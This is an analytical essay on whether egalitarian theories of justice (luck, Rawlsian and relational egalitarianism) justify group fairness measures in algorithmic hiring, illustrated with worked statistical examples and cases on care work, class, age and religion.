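# How egalitarian principles cover race and gender, and whether they justify group fairness

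## The argument from equality to group fairness

Egalitarians believe people should be equal in some respect that matters to justice, but they disagree about which. Some want people to have equal shares of a good such as resources, opportunities or welfare. Others want people to relate to one another as equals, without hierarchy or subordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes both views, and lists race and gender among the hierarchies that keep present societies far short of the egalitarian ideal.

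From the mid-2000s, computer scientists began to write down conditions that a predictive model must meet to count as fair in decisions such as hiring, lending and bail. Many of these conditions require some statistic, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across racial or gender groups. Using the moral view to justify such a condition takes a further argument, and several steps of that argument are open to dispute.

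### A hiring case

The computer scientist Reuben Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who uses a model to predict from each application whether the candidate would make a good employee. The employer interviews everyone whose prediction is positive enough. The model gives positive predictions to men more often than to women and non-binary people, so the employer modifies it. As a result, one man does not get an interview. He complains, pointing to women with very similar qualifications who did get one.

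Gender is a protected characteristic, which means that law or morality forbids certain unequal treatment based on it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *lecture 24*, US law generally prohibits discrimination by race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin or age in areas such as employment, housing and lending, but the list does not include caste. Morality may well protect more characteristics than the law does.

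The employer has imposed a form of group fairness, which requires some statistic of a decision procedure to be equal across groups. The man is appealing to individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task receive similar outcomes.

### What the measures require

To illustrate the difference, suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. The model gives each applicant a high or low score, and the employer interviews everyone with a high score.

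| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High score, interviewed | 100 | 50 |
| of these, would be good employees | 80 | 40 |
| Low score, not interviewed | 100 | 150 |
| of these, would be good employees | 20 | 30 |

Write $A$ for a person's group, $R$ for the score, and $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable decision, here an interview. $Y=1$ means that the person meets the target, here that he or she would make a good employee. Statistical parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions in any two groups $a$ and $b$:

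$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The employer's model fails, since half the men get interviews and only a quarter of the women.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their base rates, that is, in the share of each group that has the outcome in question. (In the table the base rates are 50% for men and 35% for women.) They proposed looking only at people who meet the target, and requiring equal true positive rates:

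$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

The model fails here too, because 80 of the 100 men who would be good employees get an interview (80%), compared with only 40 of the 70 women who would be (57%).

Calibration concerns the scores. It requires a given score $r$ to mean the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b)$$

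The model is faultless by this measure, because a high score means an 80% chance of being a good employee for both men and women, and a low score means a 20% chance.

An employer who wants "group fairness" still has to choose a definition, because different definitions require different decisions. If there are 150 interviews to give out, statistical parity requires 75 men and 75 women, while calibration requires no change. Equal true positive rates require about 79 men and 71 women, if the employer replaces high-scoring men with low-scoring women.

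Suppose the employer chooses statistical parity, draws 75 of the 100 high-scoring men by lot, and invites all 50 high-scoring women and 25 women with low scores. The man who complains is one of the 25 who lost the draw. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give his complaint a mathematical form. They treat a decision procedure $M$ as something that assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution over outcomes, $M(x)$, and they require, for every pair of people $x$ and $y$,

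$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d$ is the similarity metric, which measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. It is 0 when they do not differ in any relevant way. $D$ measures how far apart their prospects are. When there are only two possible outcomes, a natural choice of $D$ is the difference between their chances of the favourable one. The condition requires that two people's prospects differ no more than the people themselves do. If the metric puts a high-scoring man and a high-scoring woman at distance 0, the corrected procedure violates the condition, because his chance of an interview is 0.75 and hers is 1.

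A sharp cut-off on a finely graded score also violates the condition, since two applicants just either side of the line get chances of 1 and 0 although they hardly differ. Giving everybody the same chance meets the condition but is useless, so Dwork and colleagues look for the procedure that best serves the decision-maker among all those that meet it.

One reason to require more than statistical parity is that an employer could satisfy it by interviewing qualified men and unqualified women at equal rates, then cite the women's poor performance as a reason not to interview women in future. Because the interview rates would match, the statistic would not show that the employer had passed over qualified women.

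### The argument in steps

Why should the employer equalise anything between men and women? Binns notes that a handful of early papers on fair machine learning refer to egalitarian philosophers such as John Rawls, and he sketches in a few sentences how egalitarianism could supply the reason. Laid out as premises and conclusions, the reasoning runs:

1. Egalitarians reject unequal distributions that rest on certain traits.
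2. Race and gender are such traits.
3. So concern about unfairness by race and gender is a subset, perhaps the paradigmatic subset, of egalitarian concern.
4. Egalitarians seek to equalise outcomes between such groups.
5. So egalitarianism seems to justify group fairness.

Conclusion 3 follows fairly safely from premises 1 and 2. Binns gives the example of a college applicant whose parents could afford expensive test tutoring. An egalitarian who denies that this luck can justify a college place is unlikely to accept that the applicant's race can.

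Premise 1 is about what can justify an inequality, while premise 4 is about the pattern that should result. A person could hold that gender never justifies giving anyone less and still think that men and women may end up with different shares for other, innocent reasons. A critic of the correction in the example above could say that no woman lost an interview because she was a woman, and that fewer women simply had high scores. The obvious reply is that the scores themselves reflect obstacles that women faced and men did not. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about how these applicants came by their records, and it is not part of premises 1 and 2.

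Binns introduces premise 4 with the words "in so far as", so he does not assert it outright. He writes only that egalitarianism "might seem to be the natural corresponding normative principle" for group fairness, but he then points out that a policymaker who has to choose a similarity metric can build egalitarian concerns into that choice. For instance, the policymaker can rate an applicant who took an exam in a second language above another with the same mark. Egalitarian concern can therefore shape individual fairness as well, and Binns's larger claim is that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. The argument for group fairness in this passage is conditional, and whoever imposes a group constraint has to show that the "in so far as" clause holds in the case at hand.

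Conclusion 5 also needs an assumption about who should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes egalitarianism as a view about the chief value of a just political system, and one firm's interview list is a small part of such a system. Dwork and colleagues call their own approach "decidedly local" and cite the warning that local solutions do not add up to a just society. An egalitarian could consistently want equal prospects for men and women and hold that schools, childcare and taxation are the places to pursue them. The argument therefore needs a reason why the employer also has a duty to pursue them when choosing whom to interview.

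### Why "treat like cases alike" is not enough

The employer and the man need a theory of equality to settle their dispute, because the maxim they both accept, that one should treat like cases alike, doesn't specify which traits to ignore. The maxim goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and Binns sees it behind individual fairness.

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the maxim "treat like people alike" is empty. Burton's reply from the same year, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the reasoning. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in any respect, the maxim would require the same treatment for everybody. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and we need a separate moral rule to identify those. Westen held that once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person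 directly, so the maxim adds nothing.

In the hiring case, the man is "like" the women who got interviews only if the comparison counts qualifications and ignores gender. A sexist employer can say that men and women are unlike, and so deserve unlike treatment. An employer who defends the correction can say that a woman who reached the same qualifications against greater obstacles is unlike the man too, and probably abler. The man and both employers can invoke the maxim without contradicting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the maxim was long the dominant view of equality and lent little support to critics of social inequality, because people who believed that slaves or the poor were inferior by nature could make the same kind of reply, that these were not like cases.

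Burton objects to Westen that rules are just as empty as the principle of equality. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether hanging the Governor in effigy is speech. The court has to ask whether the act is more like a public speech against the Governor or more like hanging a person, which is again a judgement of likeness. If emptiness were a reason to banish equality from moral argument, it would be a reason to banish rules too. This is a good reply to Westen's proposal that we give up the language of equality, though Westen stood by his thesis in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983). But the reply does not help the man, because Burton agrees that somebody has to decide which likenesses count and that the words "treat like cases alike" do not specify which.

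Stating the maxim as a formula does not settle which people count as similar. Dwork and colleagues assume the metric $d$ rather than derive it. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and say it may have to be society's best available approximation. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that people have rival theories of what makes two persons similar, which makes it harder to agree on a metric. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that defining the metric seems to require solving a fairness problem in its own right. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the condition to job applicants and suggests comparing them on education and job experience, a sensible choice that does not follow from the formula. According to *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on the ethics of machine learning, individual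 fairness limits differences in treatment by race or gender only where people have already agreed that these traits are irrelevant to the task.

Group measures do no better in this respect. Each of the three can be read as a version of the maxim. Statistical parity treats all applicants as alike, whatever their group; equal true positive rates treat as alike all those who would do the job well; and calibration treats as alike all those with the same score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* finds the same problem in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, where the maxim supports both the measure that the program's critics used and the one that its defenders used. The formulas also don't specify which groups to compare, since the algebra is the same whether $A$ stands for gender, handedness or star sign.

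### Where the argument can fail

We need a further principle to determine which traits may not be the basis for an inequality, and premise 1 relies on egalitarianism to supply it. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantage that people did not choose, while relational egalitarians object to hierarchy and stigma. Whether premises 1 and 2 are true, and why, therefore depends on which egalitarian view the employer adopts.

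Conclusion 3 is that race and gender are "perhaps" the paradigm of egalitarian concern. This claim also needs support, because people don't choose their height or native talent either, yet few firms adjust their models for those traits.

The argument depends most on premise 4. That premise holds only if inequality between groups is unjust in itself, or if a gap between groups is good evidence that particular people have suffered an injustice. These two defences lead to different policies when the evidence is weak. Premise 4 also faces a difficulty, because the employer could reach statistical parity by interviewing only 50 men and the same 50 women as before. Fifty men would then lose their interviews and no woman would gain one, yet an egalitarian who values only equal outcomes would have no grounds to object.

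Even if the employer accepts premise 4, they must answer two more questions to reach conclusion 5. The first is which statistic the principle supports, since "equal outcomes" fits statistical parity far better than calibration. The second is why the constraint should apply to groups, when a similarity metric that accounted for the women's obstacles might serve the same principle by comparing pairs of applicants.

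## Choosing an egalitarian principle that covers race and gender

Three egalitarian principles can support the claim that nobody should be worse off because of race or gender. Luck egalitarians object to unchosen disadvantage, and relational egalitarians object to hierarchy. Under John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it should have equal prospects. All three principles rule out refusing to hire black applicants. They differ on what should be equal, and on cases in which a person's own decisions partly explain why she is worse off.

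### Luck egalitarianism

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, took the basic egalitarian aim to be to stop exploitation and brute luck from affecting who gets what. Brute luck is luck that does not come from a gamble or risk the person could have avoided. Someone who gambles away his savings has no claim on others, while someone who falls ill through no fault of his own does. Applied to race and gender, the reasoning is:

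1. It is unjust for one person to be worse off than another, unless the difference reflects their own choices or faults.
2. Some people are worse off than others because employers, schools or lenders give them less on account of their race or gender.
3. They did not choose this treatment and could not reasonably have avoided it.
4. So their disadvantage is unjust.

Premise 1 doesn't mention race or gender. They appear only in premise 2, as part of the explanation of how particular people came to have less. Anyone who uses the argument needs evidence for that explanation.

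Luck egalitarians disagree about what "worse off" should measure. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, measures welfare, by which he means the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after thinking calmly with full information. He does not want everyone to end up with the same welfare, since people may gamble or choose to live for something other than themselves. He wants them to have the same opportunity for it. In a postscript from 1995 he puts the idea roughly like this. At the start of adulthood, person $i$ has a set $S_i$ of possible life strategies, and each strategy $s$ gives some expected lifetime welfare $W_i$. Two people have equal opportunity when the best they could expect is the same:

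$$\max_{s \in S_i} E[W_i \mid s] = \max_{s \in S_j} E[W_j \mid s]$$

He then adjusts for people who, through no fault of their own, are worse at recognizing the prudent course or sticking to it.

Suppose two school-leavers, one white and one black, have the same abilities and tastes. Each can take an office job worth 60 units of welfare or train as a lawyer. Training leads to a life worth 100 if a law firm hires them and 40 if none does. Because firms favour white applicants, the white school-leaver's chance of being hired is 80% and the black school-leaver's is 50%. Training is therefore the better option for both, with an expected welfare of 88 for the white school-leaver and 70 for the black school-leaver. Now suppose the white school-leaver trains and the black school-leaver takes the office job. The gap in expected welfare is 28, but only 10 of that comes from her decision. The other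 18 would have remained even if she had trained. So the fact that someone made a choice does not show that the whole gap is fair.

Cohen thinks welfare is too narrow a measure. A disabled man with a sunny temperament may have plenty of opportunity for happiness, but egalitarians would still want to give him a wheelchair. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to "advantage", which includes resources as well as welfare. He admits that he has no systematic account of what counts as an advantage or of how to add different kinds together.

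The choice of measure matters for gender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that girls learned from infancy to be weak and obedient and to care mostly about their looks. A woman with that upbringing might be content with a small income and no profession. If we measured only her contentment, we might find nothing to object to. Cohen can object that she has fewer resources than her brother. Arneson has a partial answer too, because he counts what she would want after full and calm reflection, though that is hard to know.

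Luck egalitarians want equal outcomes for men and women, or for black and white people, only where the members of the two groups have made similar choices from similar options. Cohen calls severe disadvantage "a fairly reliable sign" of unequal access, so a large gap between groups is a reason to suspect injustice. But luck egalitarians aim to equalize access, and they compare persons rather than groups. The economist John Roemer has proposed separating choice from circumstance by comparing each person's effort with that of others from the same background. Group preferences in hiring can still follow from luck egalitarianism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the luck egalitarian Shlomi Segall supports affirmative action to the extent that it makes up for the worse opportunities for welfare that members of disadvantaged groups did not choose.

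### Why it does not matter whether the trait is chosen

In a common but mistaken shorter version of the argument, race and gender are unjust grounds for inequality because nobody chooses them.

An unchosen trait need not produce injustice. *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* (Tan, 2008) gives the example of eye colour, which is entirely a matter of luck. It raises no question of justice in our society because our institutions do not make anyone's opportunities depend on it. It would raise one if they favoured people with brown eyes. Tan concludes that luck egalitarians should object to how institutions turn natural facts into social advantages and disadvantages, not to the natural facts themselves.

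A disadvantage based on a trait that someone chose can also be unjust. Suppose a woman converts to Islam as an adult, after long thought, and her employer then stops promoting her because of it. She did not choose her employer's reaction, even though she chose her religion.

This case is difficult for luck egalitarians. Arneson thinks it fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices. If the woman knew what her employer was like, she could foresee losing her chance of promotion, so she might count as responsible for the loss. Arneson even suggests that we might hold a man responsible for a conversion that lowers his prospects of welfare.

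The best reply is to compare the options that people had before they chose. A colleague who converts to Christianity can practise his faith and still be promoted, while the Muslim convert has to choose between the two. On Cohen's account, choice excuses an inequality only when people chose against a background of equal access, which she did not have. Her disadvantage comes from the employer's policy, which made her give up promotion to practise her faith. The same reply applies to a woman who enters a trade knowing that its foremen dislike women.

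Most believers are not converts. Cohen says that people usually no more choose their religion than they choose their first language, and that a convinced believer can't choose to stop believing any more than he can choose to stop believing that the world is round. Still, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon had pointed out that it would be odd to compensate someone for the guilt his religion makes him feel. Cohen mostly agrees and amends his principle so that egalitarians should compensate for disadvantages that both do not trace to a person's choice and are ones the person would choose not to suffer. The believer thinks he ought to feel guilty, so he would not choose to be rid of the guilt. But a poor believer whose faith requires a pilgrimage would choose to be rid of the fare, because the expense is not part of the reason for going.

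Losing a promotion is much more like the fare than the guilt, because being held back by an employer is not part of being a Muslim. So luck egalitarianism protects both the convert and the person born into the faith. Similarly, for race and gender, a luck egalitarian has to establish where the disadvantage came from, but doesn't have to prove that the trait is innate or fixed.

### Fair equality of opportunity

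The weakest ideal of equal opportunity was once called "careers open to talents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, it requires that desirable positions be open to all applicants and go to the best qualified. Even this ideal forbids much discrimination. Investors violate it if they avoid a company because its chief executive is black, and so do customers who boycott a shop because its owner is Jewish.

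It also counts against the employer who reached statistical parity by inviting 25 low-scoring women in place of 25 high-scoring men. The employer may draw lots among equally qualified men but may not pass over better-qualified applicants. To defend the invitations, the employer would have to argue that the scores understate what these women can do.

Formal equality of opportunity does nothing about how people become qualified. If only the rich can afford good schools, the rich will win most of the fair competitions. Rawls's principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is meant to deal with this. It requires that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever social class they were born into.

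Rawls framed the principle around class, and if we read it literally, a society could satisfy it and still hold women back. Suppose these are the chances of reaching a senior post among people with the same talent and willingness:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Born to poor parents | 40% | 20% |
| Born to rich parents | 40% | 20% |

Class of origin makes no difference to anyone's prospects here, but being a woman halves them. To condemn this, we have to put the principle more generally and add two premises:

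1. A person's prospects of reaching desirable positions should depend only on native talent and on willingness to use it.
2. Race and gender are neither talent nor willingness.
3. If society brings up the members of one race or gender to have less ambition, the resulting difference in willingness does not justify a difference in prospects.
4. So it is unjust for race or gender to lower a person's prospects, whether directly or through upbringing.

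Premise 2 is easy to accept. We disregard class because people do not earn their starting place in society, and they do not earn their race or sex either. Premise 3 is more contentious, and it matters more for gender. If the women in the table had learned as girls that senior posts were not for them, many would never have sought one, and we would have counted them as less willing. The result would then have satisfied the principle. But once we start correcting willingness for upbringing, it is hard to know where to stop. Rawls wrote, in a passage that Cohen quotes, that how hard people are prepared to try depends partly on their natural abilities and the options they have.

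Rawls wrote little about race and gender. In *A Theory of Justice* he normally judged a society from the position of equal citizenship and from the various levels of income and wealth. If a society assigned unequal basic rights by sex or race, he would also judge it from the position of each sex or race. Men could have greater rights only if this benefited women and was acceptable from women's point of view, which he thought would seldom if ever be true. He assumed that a just society would not need these extra positions. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) he conceded that the earlier book had left out the problems of existing discrimination, but he denied that this was a fault in the theory, because its first task was to describe a just society.

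Susan Moller Okin objected in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that Rawls assumed families were just without examining them, although girls and boys acquire their unequal expectations in the family. She still thought feminists could use his method. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and Okin argued that people who really did not know their sex would want to reform the division of work at home.

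Tommie Shelby argued in *Race and Social Justice* (2004) that putting fair equality of opportunity into practice would remove many of the economic burdens left by past racism, because the victims' children would have the same prospects as others with equal gifts. Charles Mills replied that Rawls designed the principle for a society without a racist past, and that it offers no guidance on how to put such a past right. Shelby's argument seems to me stronger on prospects, since equalising them would help those children whatever made their parents poor. Mills has the stronger argument on apology, restitution and stigma, which are not matters of equal prospects.

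Under fair equality of opportunity, the thing to equalise is people's chances of reaching desirable positions. Equal results for groups follow only on a further condition. Write $S$ for reaching a senior post, $t$ for native talent, $w$ for willingness and $A$ for group. A group's rate of success is

$$P(S \mid A=a) = \sum_{t,w} P(S \mid t,w,A=a)\,P(t,w \mid A=a)$$

The principle requires the first factor to be the same for every group. Success rates will then be equal if talent and willingness are distributed the same way in each group, but may differ otherwise. So someone who infers injustice from a gap in senior posts is assuming that the distributions are the same or, by premise 3, that they differ only because of unequal upbringing.

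It is also unclear why chances at jobs should matter more than everything else a person might have. Segall treats jobs as one source of welfare among many and complains that Rawls never fully justified giving them their own principle. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who otherwise sides with Rawls, agrees that the justification is incomplete.

### Relational egalitarianism

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, complained that egalitarian philosophers had spent their time on beach bums and people with expensive hobbies, and had lost sight of race, gender, class and caste. She went back to what egalitarian political movements had fought against. Their opponents believed in ranking human beings by worth, and thought that those of higher rank could exclude, command, exploit and despise those below them. On her view the injustice lies in those relations, and unequal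 shares of goods are mostly their result. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. It is unjust for some people to dominate, exploit, marginalise or demean others, or to inflict violence on them, except in just punishment or defence against violence.
2. Racism and sexism are systems in which people do these things to others whom they rank as inferior by race or sex.
3. So racial and gender hierarchy is unjust in itself.
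4. Unequal shares of goods are unjust when they help to produce such a hierarchy, result from it or form part of it.

Anderson's argument doesn't depend on what anyone chose. An employer who treats Muslims as inferior wrongs the Muslim convert in the same way as the lifelong believer. Her view also covers wrongs that don't involve a lack of income or jobs, such as when gay and lesbian people can't appear in public as who they are without shame or fear of violence. A luck egalitarian could count that fear as a loss of welfare and offer money as compensation. Anderson replies that a remedy should match the injustice, and that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression.

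A similar idea appears in American constitutional law. The Equal Protection Clause forbids a state to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. On one reading, the clause bans discrimination, so officials must treat like cases alike by neutral and objective means. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that this reading was inadequate and that courts should instead ask whether a practice harms a group's status. Young, in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, finds Fiss's reading more plausible given the clause's origins. She explains that if people start from very different social positions, treating them identically can preserve the inequality and sometimes reinforce it. She also agrees with him that we cannot describe a harm to status without referring to social groups, though she thinks he treats groups too much like natural objects.

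Suppose a state agency selects its managers with a test on which women do badly. If the agency marks every paper in the same way, it has treated like cases alike. Fiss would ask whether the test helps to keep women in a subordinate position. The answer depends not only on the pass rates but also on what the posts are, who holds power in them, and whether the result confirms an existing belief that women are unfit to govern. Fiss's standard can therefore condemn an impartial test, but not for a gap in pass rates alone. The Equal Protection Clause binds states, so an objection to a private employer's test would have to rest on other law or on the moral argument.

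Relational egalitarians think people should be equal in standing. Anderson says that two people are equal when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other could accept, and when they take it for granted that they will consult and recognise one another. She also wants to guarantee everyone, for life, the goods they need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part as equal citizens. Beyond that, equal outcomes between groups are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal standing. Men and women might have the same average income in a country where wives must obey their husbands, and one group might earn a little less than another without anyone looking down on it or having power over it.

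Luck egalitarians regard this second possibility as a gap in the theory. Tan points out that once everybody's basic needs are met, a society can still divide the rest more or less fairly. If black workers earned 5% less than white workers for reasons outside their control, and nobody's standing suffered, a luck egalitarian would still call the difference unjust. A relational egalitarian would have to show that it affects people's relations. For race, that is usually not difficult, because a persistent pay gap tends to feed beliefs about inferiority, but the argument then depends on a claim about what the pay gap causes.

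### People who care for dependants

Anderson's most important objection to luck egalitarianism about gender concerns people who look after children and the sick. This work is often unpaid and leaves little time to earn a decent wage. Almost all of those who do it are women, and they tend to rely on a partner's wage or welfare payments, or to be very poor. Relying on a partner's wage exposes them to exploitation, violence and domination. But they took on the work voluntarily, so a luck egalitarian seems bound to say that they have no claim.

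Anderson's harshest example is Eric Rakowski, who on her reading treats care for one's family as a lifestyle that other people need not subsidise. She accepts that most luck egalitarians are milder and would say that a poor child has suffered bad brute luck and deserves help. But she doubts that they have any basis for helping the child's mother, who is as talented as anyone else and has chosen to use her talents in a way that pays little or nothing.

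The texts give her considerable support. Arneson compares someone who zealously pursues his own welfare with someone who devotes himself to saving the whales, and finds nothing unjust if the second ends up with less. Roemer, explaining the position he attributes to Arneson and Cohen, writes that society "owes people no compensation on account of their moral views". Anderson calls the result "egalitarianism for egoists alone". Everybody needs care for long periods, so a society can continue only if many adults provide it. Not everyone can live by a principle that keeps people equal only as long as they avoid this work.

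Knight replies in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* that Anderson overlooks moderate versions of the view and exaggerates how far luck egalitarians are committed to unregulated market choices. Cohen's principle shows how a moderate version could work. A father can often have children and a career without giving up much pay, because somebody else does the caring. If a mother in the same position must give up one to have the other, the two did not have equal access to advantage, and her choice does not excuse the inequality. This reply, already given for the convert, deals with much real disadvantage, but it depends on men and women facing different options. If caring required the same sacrifices of both sexes and women still did more of it, a luck egalitarian who relied on this reply alone would have to accept the result.

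Another reply is that perhaps people should lose their claims to equality only through faulty or reckless choices. Suppose a passer-by jumps into a river to save a drowning child and is badly injured. She acted freely and knew the risk, yet it would be strange to say that justice gives her no claim because she brought the injury on herself. Nir Eyal defended a view of this kind in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* (2007). On such a view, someone who gives up her wages to nurse her father keeps her claim to equality because she has done nothing wrong, and so does a man who does the same.

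This answers Anderson more fully but substantially changes the theory. In a response to Anderson, Arneson (1999) still described the luck egalitarian ideal as allowing inequalities that arise from "voluntary choice or faulty conduct", so choice without fault is enough to justify an inequality. If innocent choices no longer justify inequality, the man who saves the whales has a claim too, and perhaps so does anyone who harmlessly prefers leisure to work. A luck egalitarian could limit the exception to people who meet a moral duty or a need that others share, but she would then have to decide which activities qualify on grounds other than luck.

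Tan offers a more modest defence. He restricts luck egalitarianism to the distribution of goods above the level of basic needs, and leaves destitution to separate duties of assistance. Those duties would keep a carer from starving because of her choice, but she might still earn far less than her husband and depend on him, which is the part of the problem that concerns gender.

### A woman who earns less after career breaks

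Suppose a woman and a man joined a firm on the same day, with the same qualifications and salary, and both later had children. She took four years off to look after hers, and he took none. She now earns £10,000 a year less than him. The pay scale accounts for £6,000 of the gap, because anyone who takes four years off for any reason falls behind by that amount. The other £4,000 arises because managers assume that mothers are not committed to their work and promote them less often.

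The £4,000 is unjust on all three principles. The woman chose to take time off, but she did not choose her managers' prejudice. She has worse prospects than men who are equally able and willing. And the managers treat mothers as a lesser kind of employee.

The £6,000 is harder to judge because a luck egalitarian needs to know what options she had. If the man could have a family without losing salary while she could not, because her husband refused to share the work or there was no affordable nursery, then much of the £6,000 reflects unequal access. If she had the same options as the man and preferred to be at home, knowing what it would cost, Arneson would let the difference stand. An egalitarian who accepts the reply about rescues would not, and would say that a father who had spent the same four years at home had the same claim.

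Under fair equality of opportunity, whether she can complain about slower promotion depends largely on whether taking four years off counts as being less willing to use her talents. If it does, she has no complaint unless her upbringing prepared her for childcare in a way that her brothers' did not. The principle concerns access to positions. Rawls regulates differences in income by the difference principle, which requires them to benefit the least advantaged. A pay gap between two people in the same post therefore need not violate fair equality of opportunity.

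A relational egalitarian would ask how the lower salary affects her position at home and at work. If it means she could not afford to leave her husband, he has power over her. Relational egalitarians disagree about how bad this is when he is kind and never uses that power. Some object only if people fail to treat each other as equals, while others object to anyone having the power to subordinate another. If she has savings and an equal say in the household, and her colleagues respect the work she did in those four years, the £6,000 may not be unjust. If it is unjust, raising her salary is only one possible remedy. Public childcare or a state income for carers might do more to free her from depending on her husband, and the firm could keep its pay scale.

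## Explaining why race and gender are central cases

Binns describes concern about unfairness by race or gender as a "perhaps paradigmatic subset" of egalitarian concern. If so, disadvantaging someone by race or gender is wrong because it violates equality in some sense, and race and gender come ahead of the many other disadvantages that people did not choose. An employer who adjusts a hiring model only for gender relies on both claims.

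The claim that race and gender are the central cases needs support, because none of the three egalitarian principles puts them first. A luck egalitarian can object in the same way to the disadvantages of having little talent, plain looks or poor parents. Rawls framed fair equality of opportunity around class, and relational egalitarians object to caste as much as to racism. So an employer who corrects for gender but does nothing for the children of cleaners must either explain why gender comes first or accept that other groups are also owed correction.

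Race and gender provide the clearest examples of injustice, but the clearest cases aren't necessarily the most urgent. Refusing to hire black applicants, for instance, is a good teaching example because hardly anyone defends it. The employer still needs to show that there is a stronger reason to correct for race and gender than for looks or height.

### What might set race and gender apart

Race and gender are socially salient, which means that they affect how teachers, employers, landlords, police officers and strangers treat a person. These effects compound. Suppose that reaching a senior post takes five selections, from a place at a good school to the final promotion, and that prejudice cuts a candidate's chance of passing each one by a tenth. Her chance of passing all five is then $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of what it would have been without prejudice. Someone whose trait matters at only one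 selection keeps 0.9 of his chance.

Salience can't be the whole explanation, because doctors and aristocrats also belong to salient groups and mostly gain from it. Race and gender are also the basis of lasting hierarchies, in which one group has a lower standing than another across society. Not every egalitarian thinks this matters. According to *What's so Bad about Discrimination?* (Segall 2012), Arneson gives no special weight to historically disadvantaged groups, so he must say that if a neutral procedure has a worse effect on black children, this matters no more than if the children were green. Segall finds that implausible, and I agree, because green children would not meet the same low expectations again from their next teacher and their first employer.

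The size of the disadvantage is a poor reason for treating race and gender as central cases. Low talent probably disadvantages many people more than their gender does, and some women are far better off than most men. Size matters more once we have a list of groups and must decide which to help first.

Race and sex are also easier to detect than talent or a bad childhood, which makes it easier for a prejudiced employer to act on them and for an auditor to compare interview rates. But a wrong does not become worse because we can measure it. If ease of detection were the employer's main reason for choosing race and gender, the choice would be based on convenience rather than on how serious the wrong is.

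Here is roughly how other traits compare:

| | Salient in many areas | Lasting hierarchy | Size of disadvantage | Easy to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | Yes | Yes | Often large | Usually |
| Social class | Yes | Yes | Often large | Partly |
| Age | Yes | Weak, since people change places | Smaller over a whole life | Yes |
| Religion | In some societies | For some faiths | Varies | Sometimes |
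| Smoking | In a few | No | Usually small | Yes |

### Class, age, religion and smoking

Social class is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep the list of central cases short. In *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle*, Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) describe a patient in a scruffy leather jacket whose doctor is brusque with him until he mentions that he is a university professor. She then looks at his file again, more closely. They cite a study in which American patients named education or income as a reason for discrimination more often than anything except race, and evidence from Britain that people from working-class families earn less than colleagues whose parents had professional jobs. In the United States, poor people are stereotyped as lazy and undeserving, much as black people are.

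Class is harder to detect than sex because it is a loose mix of income, accent, tastes, connections and parents' occupations. But race is also a loose mix, of skin colour, hair, ancestry and sometimes accent. An employer can record class background by asking what jobs an applicant's parents did.

Age is salient nearly everywhere, and an employer can infer it from a CV. The usual reason for treating age discrimination as less serious is that everybody ages. Suppose a firm pays all its staff £20,000 a year for their first twenty years and £40,000 for the next twenty. The young earn half as much as the old, but everyone who stays for all forty years earns £1.2 million. If the firm instead pays women £20,000 and men £40,000 throughout, the women end up with £800,000 and the men with £1.6 million.

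The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure accepts this reasoning about whole lives but doesn't think it settles the matter. She considers a city where everyone spends their youth in a lovely home and their old age in a miserable, overcrowded one. Lifetime shares are equal, but she argues that young and old should also be able to relate as equals at every moment, and that they probably couldn't in this city. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, adds that "we all age" is true only of chronological age, and even then leaves out people who die young. If employers avoid people who look or seem old, some workers will face this at 45 and others never will. The burdens also don't even out if a firm that underpays the young switches to underpaying the old halfway through someone's career, since she will then have been underpaid at both ages.

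Whether hierarchy gives a reason to compare outcomes by religion depends on the society. In one country, employers, landlords and border officials may treat people differently for being Muslim, while in another hardly anyone does. Hierarchy gives a reason for the comparison in the first country. It gives much less reason to compare two Protestant denominations whose members nobody can tell apart, even if an audit finds a gap in their outcomes.

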